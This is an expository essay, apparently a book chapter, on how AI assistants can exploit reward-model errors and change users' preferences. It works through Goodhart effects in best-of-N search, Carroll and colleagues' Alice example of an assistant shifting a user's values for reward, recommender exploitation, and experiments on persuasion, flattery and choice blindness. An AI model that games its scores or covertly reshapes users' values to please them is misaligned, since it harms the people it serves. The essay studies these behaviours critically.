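*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the trouble starts. If scores are normal, with means *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *μ*<sub>w</sub> for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations *σ*<sub>c</sub> and *σ*<sub>w</sub>, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

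*n* = exp[(*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(*σ*<sub>w</sub> − *σ*<sub>c</sub>)²].

The formula applies when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Suppose the plans Ruth would endorse score 2 points higher on average than the others, and the standard deviation is 1 for the plans she would endorse and 1.5 for the rest. With about 3,000 options, the highest-scoring plan she would reject can be expected to score as high as the highest-scoring plan she would endorse. If the difference in averages is only 1 point, this happens with about 7 options.

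During training, developers often use a penalty to keep a system close to its earlier behavior. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new behavior departs from the old. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail to prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, taking an action with a score of a million once in every thousand decisions raises the average score by about 1,000 and leaves 99.9% of behavior unchanged. A system can therefore get a very high score, incur almost no penalty, and be no more useful than before. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty increases true value.

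Evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized model and found scores consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and reward models and found few failures, all in code generation. But the answers in the second study came in pools of 32, so its results cannot show what a larger search would find.

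Math and coding answers are also easier to check than plans for a person's life. A model of Ruth probably makes its largest errors on plans unlike anything she has done or discussed, because it has the least evidence about them. Many of these plans will be bad, and the model will overrate some of them enough to put them at the top of the list. It is therefore least safe to assume that errors are equal and independent when the system is searching for an unusually good life, even though a detailed model seems most attractive for that task.

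### Keeping errors from becoming actions

One remedy is to limit how strongly the assistant favors its highest scores. For example, it could pick at random from the ten highest-scoring plans out of 1,000, which makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as under a random choice from all 1,000. This kind of rule is called a quantilizer. According to the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, such a cap still produces positive value when errors are heavy-tailed. Alternatively, Ruth could choose from the same ten plans. The next table compares these rules, again with an ordinary error of 0.5.

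| Rule for choosing among 1,000 plans | True value, ordinary errors only | True value, with gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Pick at random from the top ten | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Ruth picks the best of the top ten | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Random choice loses some value when the model's errors are ordinary but preserves most of it when some errors are gross. The protection also depends on where the 1,000 plans come from. If they resemble things Ruth has done or approved before, the model has more evidence about them and should make fewer large errors, but the assistant will rarely suggest anything new, such as a class for Dora.

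A developer could also use labeled data to decide how far to search. Gui and colleagues used half of their labeled answers to estimate whether the top scores were trustworthy and to set a cap on *N*, then checked the cap on the other half. For Ruth, the labels would have to be her own judgments. She should judge the plans that the model scores highest, since a random sample would mostly contain plans the assistant would never choose.

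An assistant that asks Ruth when it is unsure would preserve more of the benefit of a wide search. If asking takes two minutes and a wrong guess wastes a three-hour evening, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. This requires it to estimate that chance well. But it can be highly confident when it is badly wrong, so if it asks only when unsure, it may act on its worst errors without asking.

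Current models also seem to ask too rarely. When a caregiver in the study by Mishra and colleagues wanted the worse option, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in only 14% of the responses examined. In the cases about children, when a parent pressed for the worse option, adding an instruction to put the patient first, explain why a request was inappropriate and offer alternatives reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 65% to 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 37% to 35%, which could have been chance.

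Letting Ruth choose gives the best result in the table, but the calculation assumes that she always recognizes the best of the ten plans. In the life-story experiment, people choosing between two lives seemed to pick the one they preferred about 85% of the time. Her judgment helps most when her errors differ from the model's. She would probably notice a double-booked summer at once. But if the model treats her impulses as values, the plans it ranks highest may appeal to those same impulses and lead her to pick the wrong one.

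An adviser can leave a choice to someone without changing the advice to suit them. A doctor can keep advising against a treatment and still accept that the patient decides. Ruth's assistant could likewise tell her that it predicts she will regret the management post, give its reasons once, and help her apply if she wants to. This respects her authority even when the model is right and she is wrong, and it limits the damage when the model is wrong. But leaving every choice to Ruth takes time. She can compare ten weekend plans over breakfast, but if each plan for her working life needs a month of reflection, ten are too many. The assistant would have to shorten the list, and Ruth could no longer choose the plans it left out.

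## How a system can satisfy preferences by changing them

An assistant could weaken Ruth's interest in the quartet even if she made every final choice herself, because it would prepare the shortlists she chose from. Her satisfaction with her Thursdays might rise, since a television series is easier to arrange than a rehearsal with three busy friends.

A system can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on monthly ratings from thousands of users, and the assistant happens to mention bad weather and traffic more often to some users than to others. A few of those who hear about them more often give up hobbies that are hard to schedule, which makes their remaining wishes easier to meet, and their ratings go up. Training then makes the assistant mention bad weather and traffic more often to everyone, while the developer sees only that ratings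 are rising.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that an assistant that only carries out requests can have the same incentive if it tries to maximize its total score over all requests. Suppose Ruth's assistant scores 9 on average for ordering dinner and 5 for finding a rehearsal date that suits four people. It gains 4 points each time Ruth asks for dinner instead, so it has a reason to discourage rehearsals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system preferences only between outcomes that involve the same requests at the same times. It would still prefer a good rehearsal date to a bad one, but would have no preference about which request Ruth made. They say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale. This design would also give the assistant no reason to avoid changing Ruth by accident.

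### Alice and the eating assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study these incentives formally. They begin with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to drop the plan and order fast food. It is unclear which of the two requests the assistant should follow.

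In a second version of the story, the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she settles into eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

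The usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions is a Markov decision process, which has a single, fixed reward function to score what happens at each step. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a process that has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as what is in Alice's refrigerator.
- *Θ* is the set of cognitive states Alice could be in. A cognitive state *θ* includes anything that affects her judgments, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
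- *A* is the set of actions the assistant can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of Alice, given the present states and the assistant's action.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward function of cognitive state *θ*. It gives the score that Alice in that state would assign to any action and its result.

Because *T* covers Alice as well as the world, an action today can change the reward function she uses to judge actions tomorrow. Each reward function can also score events that happen while she is in a different state, so the one she has in January can score a dinner in June. The five parts don't determine which reward function's scores the assistant should add up. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function she could come to have.

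Some invented numbers show how the incentive arises. Supporting the diet scores 8 at first by Alice's original values, then 7 in each later period, because the novelty wears off while her values stay the same. Feeding the habit scores 2 at first by those same values, but 9 in each later period by the values it has produced.

| Later periods counted | Total for supporting the diet | Total for feeding the habit |
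|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 | 29 |
| 4 | 36 | 38 |
| 10 | 78 | 92 |

Changing Alice loses 6 points at the start and gains 2 in every later period, so it raises the total score if the assistant plans more than three periods ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases like this, with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by making the change.

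A developer could have the assistant give less weight to the future. If each period counts for no more than three quarters of the one before, feeding the habit never scores higher than supporting the diet. But a shorter horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait pleases people today but makes them distrust the recommendations later, so a system that counts only today's reaction will choose it, while one that also counts later reactions may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

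### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight plausible ways of deciding whose scores count. They find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Notion | Values that score the system's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | Favors making the person easier to satisfy |
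| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Favors this even more, because earlier objections do not count |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Resists later changes of mind and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at each moment without the system | Cannot aim for better development than the person would have had alone, and can still cause unwanted influence |
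| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, counting only immediate effects | Can still cause unwanted influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged to be correct | Depends on that judgment, and can still move the person away from those values |
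| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The totals of 92 and 78 for ten later periods use real-time reward. Under final reward, the habit-loving Alice scores all eleven periods at 9, so the habit has the higher total, 99 to 78. Its total would be higher even with one later period, 18 to 15. Initial reward reverses the result, because the habit totals only 22 if the first Alice would give it a 2 every time.

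Initial reward can lock people into their old preferences, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. If Alice recovers and her doctor says she can relax the diet, an assistant with this goal will try to keep her on it. In another of the paper's examples, Bob may already love conspiracy theories when a developer records his values. If he later loses interest on his own, a feed that serves those recorded values will try to revive it.

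Pursuing someone's initial values can also change those values. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but the assistant should still keep him writing if it goes by his original values.

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on what would have happened without the assistant. This is awkward for Alice, who may have asked for help because she expected to slip. If she would have come to love fast food on her own, natural shifts reward would have the assistant encourage the habit, and constrained real-time reward would forbid it from helping her keep caring about her health. It can also be hard to define "doing nothing" for a system that must show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues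 treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

ParetoUD requires both Pareto efficiency, which means that no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another, and unambiguous desirability, which means that no version would rather have no assistant. A habit-loving Alice gets a veto even if she never exists, because the assistant could bring her about. She would rather have no assistant than one that refuses her burgers, so the assistant cannot support the diet. It cannot feed the habit either, because the first Alice vetoes that. It can do only what both would welcome, such as finding cheaper groceries. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing passes this test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

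The five-step argument relies on privileged reward because it treats a person's considered judgments as the correct ones. Derek's case shows a problem with this. A system could faithfully pursue what Ruth would judge good after reflection and, in doing so, turn her into someone who disagrees with that judgment.

The methods developers already use are closest to the notions that do worst in Alice's case. Recommender systems trained on long-run engagement approximate real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished responses, which resembles final reward. A response that has won the rater over by the end scores well, whether it helped or flattered them.

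A defender of real-time reward could say that the assistant perhaps did the right thing, since Alice is unhappy with it for one period and very happy with it for ten. This assumes that a 2 from the first Alice and a 9 from the later Alice are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that letting each version of Alice adjust her scores would not be a neutral way to correct the scale. The first Alice could protect herself by rating the habit at −1,000, but the later Alice could answer with 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop there.

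Another reply is that an ordinary decision process could handle all this if the state of the world included Alice's values. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary process with one fixed reward function can represent any notion of alignment that scores whole histories. This helps with the computation, but someone still has to choose the notion before writing the function.

### Whether a detailed model protects the person

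A detailed model of Alice could help prevent the change. The developer could freeze a copy in January and have it score the assistant's later plans. It would give feeding the habit 22 and the alternative 78. To avoid locking Alice into her January preferences, the developer could use the copy as an alarm instead of a goal. If the copy predicted that Alice would object to where the assistant's plans were leading, the assistant would have to discuss this with her before continuing.

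The same detail also makes Alice easier to change. A model that predicts how she will respond next year has to capture how what she hears and does changes her values. It might show that she ignores advertisements for burgers but relaxes about her diet whenever someone mentions her grandmother, who ate everything and lived to 95. Suppose this lets the assistant ease her into the habit so gently that the first period scores 6 instead of 2. Under real-time reward, the habit then has the higher total after two later periods, 24 to 22, instead of after four.

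Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only people's values has to offer them something worthwhile to achieve its goals, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit these and give nothing in return.

The paper illustrates this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features related to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, related to irrationalities. The video's distance from the user is Δ<sub>R</sub> on the first set and Δ<sub>p</sub> on the second, and the user watches to the end with probability exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²). But the user's benefit is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², so only a match with their preferences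 benefits them. A benefit of zero means the video is as good as whatever else they would have done.

When a recommender knew everything about the user and tried to maximize completed videos, the user finished about 77% of its videos, and the average benefit to the user was about −2.4. When a recommender with the same knowledge picked the video the user would most enjoy, the user finished only about 46%, but the average benefit was about +3. Other recommenders tried to maximize completed videos but started with partial knowledge. Of these, the one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm at first. As it learned the user's irrationalities from what they watched, the average benefit fell toward −2.4.

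The simulation partly assumes its conclusion, because exploiting an irrationality can never benefit the user. It also keeps the user's values fixed, so it can show exploitation but not drift. Its most useful result is that identical knowledge led to −2.4 under one goal and +3 under the other. Hiding a person's irrationalities from a system with the wrong goal only delayed the harm. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer systems to learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behavior. This is hard for Ruth, because an assistant that knows nothing of her impulses will mistake some of them for values.

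### Which changes are legitimate

Preventing every change would also be wrong, so a system or its developer needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. At first, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for evenings when she is tired. They give the same scores to Bob, who hates conspiracy theories but would love them if his feed converted him. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores and how actions change them cannot match both reactions, because those are the same in both cases.

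Some people on alignment forums hold that a person's ultimate values should never change. On this view, changes that look legitimate are only changes in means, as when Ruth moves rehearsals to Tuesdays because she values playing. Its supporters accept that real people confuse means with ends and that their values do drift. But the view seems too strict, because it implies that someone who took up an instrument to make friends should not come to love music for its own sake.

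A more moderate view accepts preference changes that come from learning and reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. It works if someone drops a diet because they learn that it was never necessary. But people also change their values on purpose, for example by practicing an art form until they appreciate it, and the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. Preferences also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

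Another possible test is whether the person approves of the change, but the result depends on when they are asked. Approval afterward is too easy to get, since Alice approves once she loves her habit. Requiring approval beforehand protects Alice but would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana while she is tired. It would be better to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they accept. Diana could say on Sunday that she wants nudges on tired evenings, and Ruth could say that friends may talk her into new music but that her assistant may not talk her out of rehearsals. This allows changes whose results nobody can foresee, because people approve the kind of influence rather than its outcome. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent such preferences, and they suggest extending it so that people can score the preference changes too.

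The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and anticipated future selves, which would stop one version of Alice from deciding everything. But someone has to choose the weights, and an assistant can influence which future selves come to exist, so it can bring about selves who approve of its plans.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold an assistant to the standards of its role than to any set of preferences. They think a good assistant lets a person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but does not manipulate or restrict those values. Developers could train systems on people's judgments of what good assistance looks like. This fits ordinary experience, since people can help friends whose values are changing without needing a theory of which self to serve. These standards are harder to apply to small effects that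 build up. Each remark about the traffic on Thursdays may be true and considerate, and a person judging one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong.

### The harm of preventing growth

Stopping people from changing can itself harm them. A society that kept its members from any pursuit that might alter their values would deny them much of the freedom to shape their own lives. People have also often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

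A helpful system could restrict this freedom without forbidding anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value collapse" when explicit measures, such as grades, narrow people's attention until they stop noticing things they care about that the measures leave out. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a precise record of Ruth's tastes could have a similar effect. It might recommend excellent chamber music for the rest of her life but never the pottery class she would have come to love.

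Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a detailed record of someone's past values could hold them back. In their model, a person's surroundings keep changing, and so do the values that suit those surroundings best. Each person gradually adapts, while their assistant updates its record of their values and pulls them back toward it. If the surroundings change at a steady rate, one person without social influences ends up (1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w* steps behind, where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the person learns from their surroundings. The next table uses this formula with the paper's default settings, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05.

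| Strength of the assistant's pull | Steps the person is behind their surroundings | Steps the assistant's record is behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 |

A stronger pull leaves the person much further behind, but the gap between the person and the assistant's record stays the same. In the model, people use this gap to decide how much to rely on the assistant, so they keep trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides part of the remaining gap.

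Faster updating reduces the lag. If *λ* rises to 0.5, a person with the default pull is 24 steps behind instead of 40. Tomašev and colleagues also propose an adaptive assistant, which weakens its pull and updates faster when the person's values no longer suit their surroundings. In their simulation, this lets people recover from a sudden change, though they warn that rapid adjustments could make a real system unstable.

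The model assumes that any surroundings have a best set of values and that people left alone move toward it, so pulling them back can be expected to do harm in the model. But if everyone around Alice eats badly, a pull toward her earlier values may be what she asked for. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. An adaptive assistant would also have to identify which values suit the person's surroundings, and nobody can measure that for a real person.

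### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and asks how to keep it within limits. It describes a person's preferences as layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, all of which change through experience. The system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

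- **Inner coherence:** it should not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they end up with.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind their preferences should not become less accurate.
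- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

These constraints protect Alice unevenly. Reflective endorsement does not protect her, because once she loves the habit, she looks back on the change with approval. Inner coherence may even count in favor of the habit, since her cravings no longer conflict with a commitment to her health once she has abandoned that commitment. Epistemic integrity helps if the assistant falsely reassures her about the risks. Bounded influence protects her most directly, because it limits how far her values can move whether or not she likes the result.

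For Ruth, bounded influence is the constraint that matters most, because the remarks about cold and traffic are true, so her beliefs remain accurate, and after two years she has no regrets. To apply this constraint, someone has to estimate how much she would have cared about the quartet without the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* allows this baseline to vary with the setting, so for a teaching system it might be the influence of a human tutor. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful course, such as an addiction. In such a case, limiting the system's influence would also limit how much it could help.

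Alice would be better protected if a change also had to be acceptable to her as she was before it, or come about in a way she had agreed to. *Constructive Alignment* does not claim that its list of requirements is the only correct one, and it leaves the size of each limit and the methods of measurement to later research. It proposes that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A program that recommends a film once a month could do without most of them, but an assistant that talks to Ruth every day for years would need them.

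## Checking whether a person's values have been moved

Nobody can limit an assistant's influence on Ruth's values without some way to measure it. Satisfaction ratings cannot do this, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the assistant's influence with that of age, illness and new friends. A better check works much like a drug trial:

1. Before anyone uses the system, record each person's judgments about what matters to them, ask which kinds of change they would welcome, and freeze a model of each person.
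2. Assign some people at random to use the system and others to go without it.
3. After a set period, ask both groups the same questions again.
4. Compare the new answers with the frozen models, and subtract the change in the comparison group from the change among users.
5. Judge each change by the standards the person had at the start and by the standards they have now.
6. Withdraw the system and test again later to see which changes persist.

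Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from people who don't. Someone already tired of their hobbies may be more likely to choose an assistant that plans quiet evenings, and the assistant would then seem to have caused the loss of interest.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of 100 people each answer 40 questions about which of two lives they would prefer, and answer them again two years later.

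| Group | Agreement with frozen model at the start | Agreement after two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 75% | 66% | −9 points |
| Comparison group | 75% | 73% | −2 points |

The change attributable to the system is (66 − 75) − (73 − 75) = −7 points. People in the comparison group are as inconsistent as the users, so ordinary inconsistency cancels out. The effects of events that affect everyone, such as a rise in rents, also cancel out.

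If agreement falls by 7 points, more than 7% of judgments have changed. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of matching a judgment. If the person reverses that judgment, the chance falls to 25%. Each reversal therefore lowers the expected number of matches by 0.5, so a 7-point fall implies that the system caused about 14 in every 100 judgments to reverse. This assumes that people are as likely to reverse judgments the model got right as ones it got wrong.

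We can infer little about Ruth from the group result. In the life-story experiment, people changed about a quarter of their answers after four weeks. If Ruth did the same on 40 questions, she would change about ten answers, and each change could raise or lower the number that match the frozen model's by one. The net effect would often be about three questions, or 8 points, even if her values had stayed the same. A fall in Ruth's match from 75% to 66% would therefore be weak evidence that her values had moved. More questions and repeated tests would help, but we still wouldn't know how her answers would have changed without the assistant.

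### Growth or drift

The 7 points also don't show whether the change was good or bad, since a new interest and a lost one can lower agreement equally. Step 5 helps tell them apart.

| Ruth's standards at the start | Ruth's standards now | Example | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | She comes to love opera | Growth |
| Object | Approve | She stops caring about the quartet | Possible hidden value drift |
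| Approve | Object | She asked for help becoming more ambitious and now regrets it | A mistake she may want to undo |
| Object | Object | She watches clips for hours and hates it | Harm that her ratings would probably reveal |

Ruth can report her present standards herself. The best evidence of her earlier standards is what she said at the start. If nobody thought to ask her then about a standard that later changed, the frozen model can predict what she would have said, but no one can check the prediction.

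Even a reliable answer would not always separate growth from drift. Dora, who thinks books are not for people like her, might have objected at the start to becoming a keen reader. Her case would fall in the same row as Ruth's loss of the quartet, and the measurement alone would not be enough to decide which change was legitimate.

### Experiments on opinions and values

Existing experiments cover only parts of this procedure, and many of them measured opinions, which can change while values stay the same. For example, someone who has always valued fairness might turn against the death penalty after learning about wrongful convictions.

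Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that favored one side leaned toward that side in their posts and in a survey afterward. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments on biased autocomplete suggestions, with 2,582 participants. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point toward the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they did not accept the suggested text. Most did not notice the bias, and warnings made little difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that opinions shift because people who write with an assistant spend less time recalling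 their own ideas and more time evaluating the ones on the screen.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai measured values in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), and their design comes closest to the procedure above. They had 200 US adults write advice for three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner is happy. After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text that AI models had written about the dilemma.

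The researchers scored how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement, compared with social ones, such as caring for others. After the conversations, this score had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the comparison group, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. People's opinions of the AI did not predict how far their values had moved. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain part of the shift.

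A shift that fades so quickly would barely show up in a test two years later, but it could still matter a great deal because people make decisions while it lasts. If Ruth discussed the management post with an assistant and accepted it that evening, she would still have the job after her values had returned to normal.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics.

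| Aim of the chatbot | Average rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the person stricter | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make the person more lenient | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion. But the persuasive chatbot always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The other four acts would not reveal this tendency because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out as an explanation for the changed ratings. A chatbot that sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would have been a stronger test.

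The paper's title also claims more than the experiment measured. People changed their judgments of the particular acts they had discussed, but their views on punishment changed much less consistently. Such a change is closer to changing an opinion than to changing what someone values in general.

### Liking and wanting

People can want something more while enjoying it less. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. If Ruth's assistant talks to her whenever she asks, it gives her the conversation she wants even if she enjoys it less each week. A test that measures only whether she gets what she wants would not detect the drop in enjoyment.

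Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

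In the first conversation, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But signs of wanting increased. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations, measured weekly, grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. Those versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

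The researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit a pattern of dependence. Some people would land in this group by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the differences between versions are more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

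Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in emotional or social health between users of the warmer and colder versions. Growing attachment could be a good sign if it came with such benefits, as it does in many friendships. A single conversation had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later. For daily users, the researchers measured that desire at the end of the month, so it is unclear how long the desire would last after the AI was gone.

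Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that even one conversation can affect whom people want to talk to next. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, 70% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared regardless of people's original preference. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

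This shift could well be learning. Participants who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, while those who had asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than expected. If a person corrects a false belief and chooses accordingly, their values have not drifted. If they also stopped confiding in friends they had valued, that would be different. The percentages can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason the 7 points couldn't.

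### Flattery and everyday use

Flattery can change people while raising their satisfaction. In the trials reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right in a conflict (by 1.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53). They also rated the quality of its answers higher and were more willing to use it again (by 0.51). The standard errors were only about 0.13 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the trials measured intentions, and someone who feels more justified in one conflict may still value friendship as much as before.

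*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, to see how often AI might distort people's judgments in ordinary use. It looked for users handing over judgments about right and wrong to the AI, which could leave them with judgments that don't reflect their own values. It also looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when the topic was relationships or lifestyle.

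In a separate set of conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe risk. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me."

These figures mostly describe risk. Sharma and colleagues had no record of what users valued beforehand and no comparison group, and they examined conversations one at a time. Regret also indicates only changes that people come to reject, so it would not reveal Ruth's loss of interest in the quartet.

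### Why people may not notice

Asking Ruth whether her values have changed would take much less work. But she would have to compare them with her memory of what she used to value, and that memory may be unreliable.

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with one they rejected and ask them why they chose it. Many people give fluent reasons for the choice they didn't make. The original study used photographs of faces, and participants objected to only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected at most 22% of the changes.

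In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the false answers last. They moved two of each participant's political answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the 140 participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the new side, while only 12% of the answers the researchers had left alone had switched sides.

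The comparison of 41% with 12% exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they were less confident about, which may switch more easily anyway. A fairer comparison also counts the altered answers that people corrected, 10% of which switched. About 26% of all altered answers then switched (0.52 × 41% + 0.48 × 10%), so the false feedback caused roughly 14 in every 100 altered answers to switch sides for at least a week. Right after the false feedback, people who gave reasons for the altered answers had shifted their attitudes further than those who only confirmed them. The main results held up in a second experiment with 232 people.

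The effect also occurs when people compare AI responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two responses and explain why. When the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, they failed to report the swap 91% of the time.

However, people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments with 64 participants, who chose between photographs or faces. Afterward, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly identified about 66% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, including 83% of those with color photographs but only 29% of those with similar black-and-white faces. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils also widened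 at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise.

The lasting effects are also uncertain. Hall and colleagues found that altered survey answers shifted voting intentions in Sweden, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in Argentina. Participants there were less confident about altered answers even when they did not object to them.

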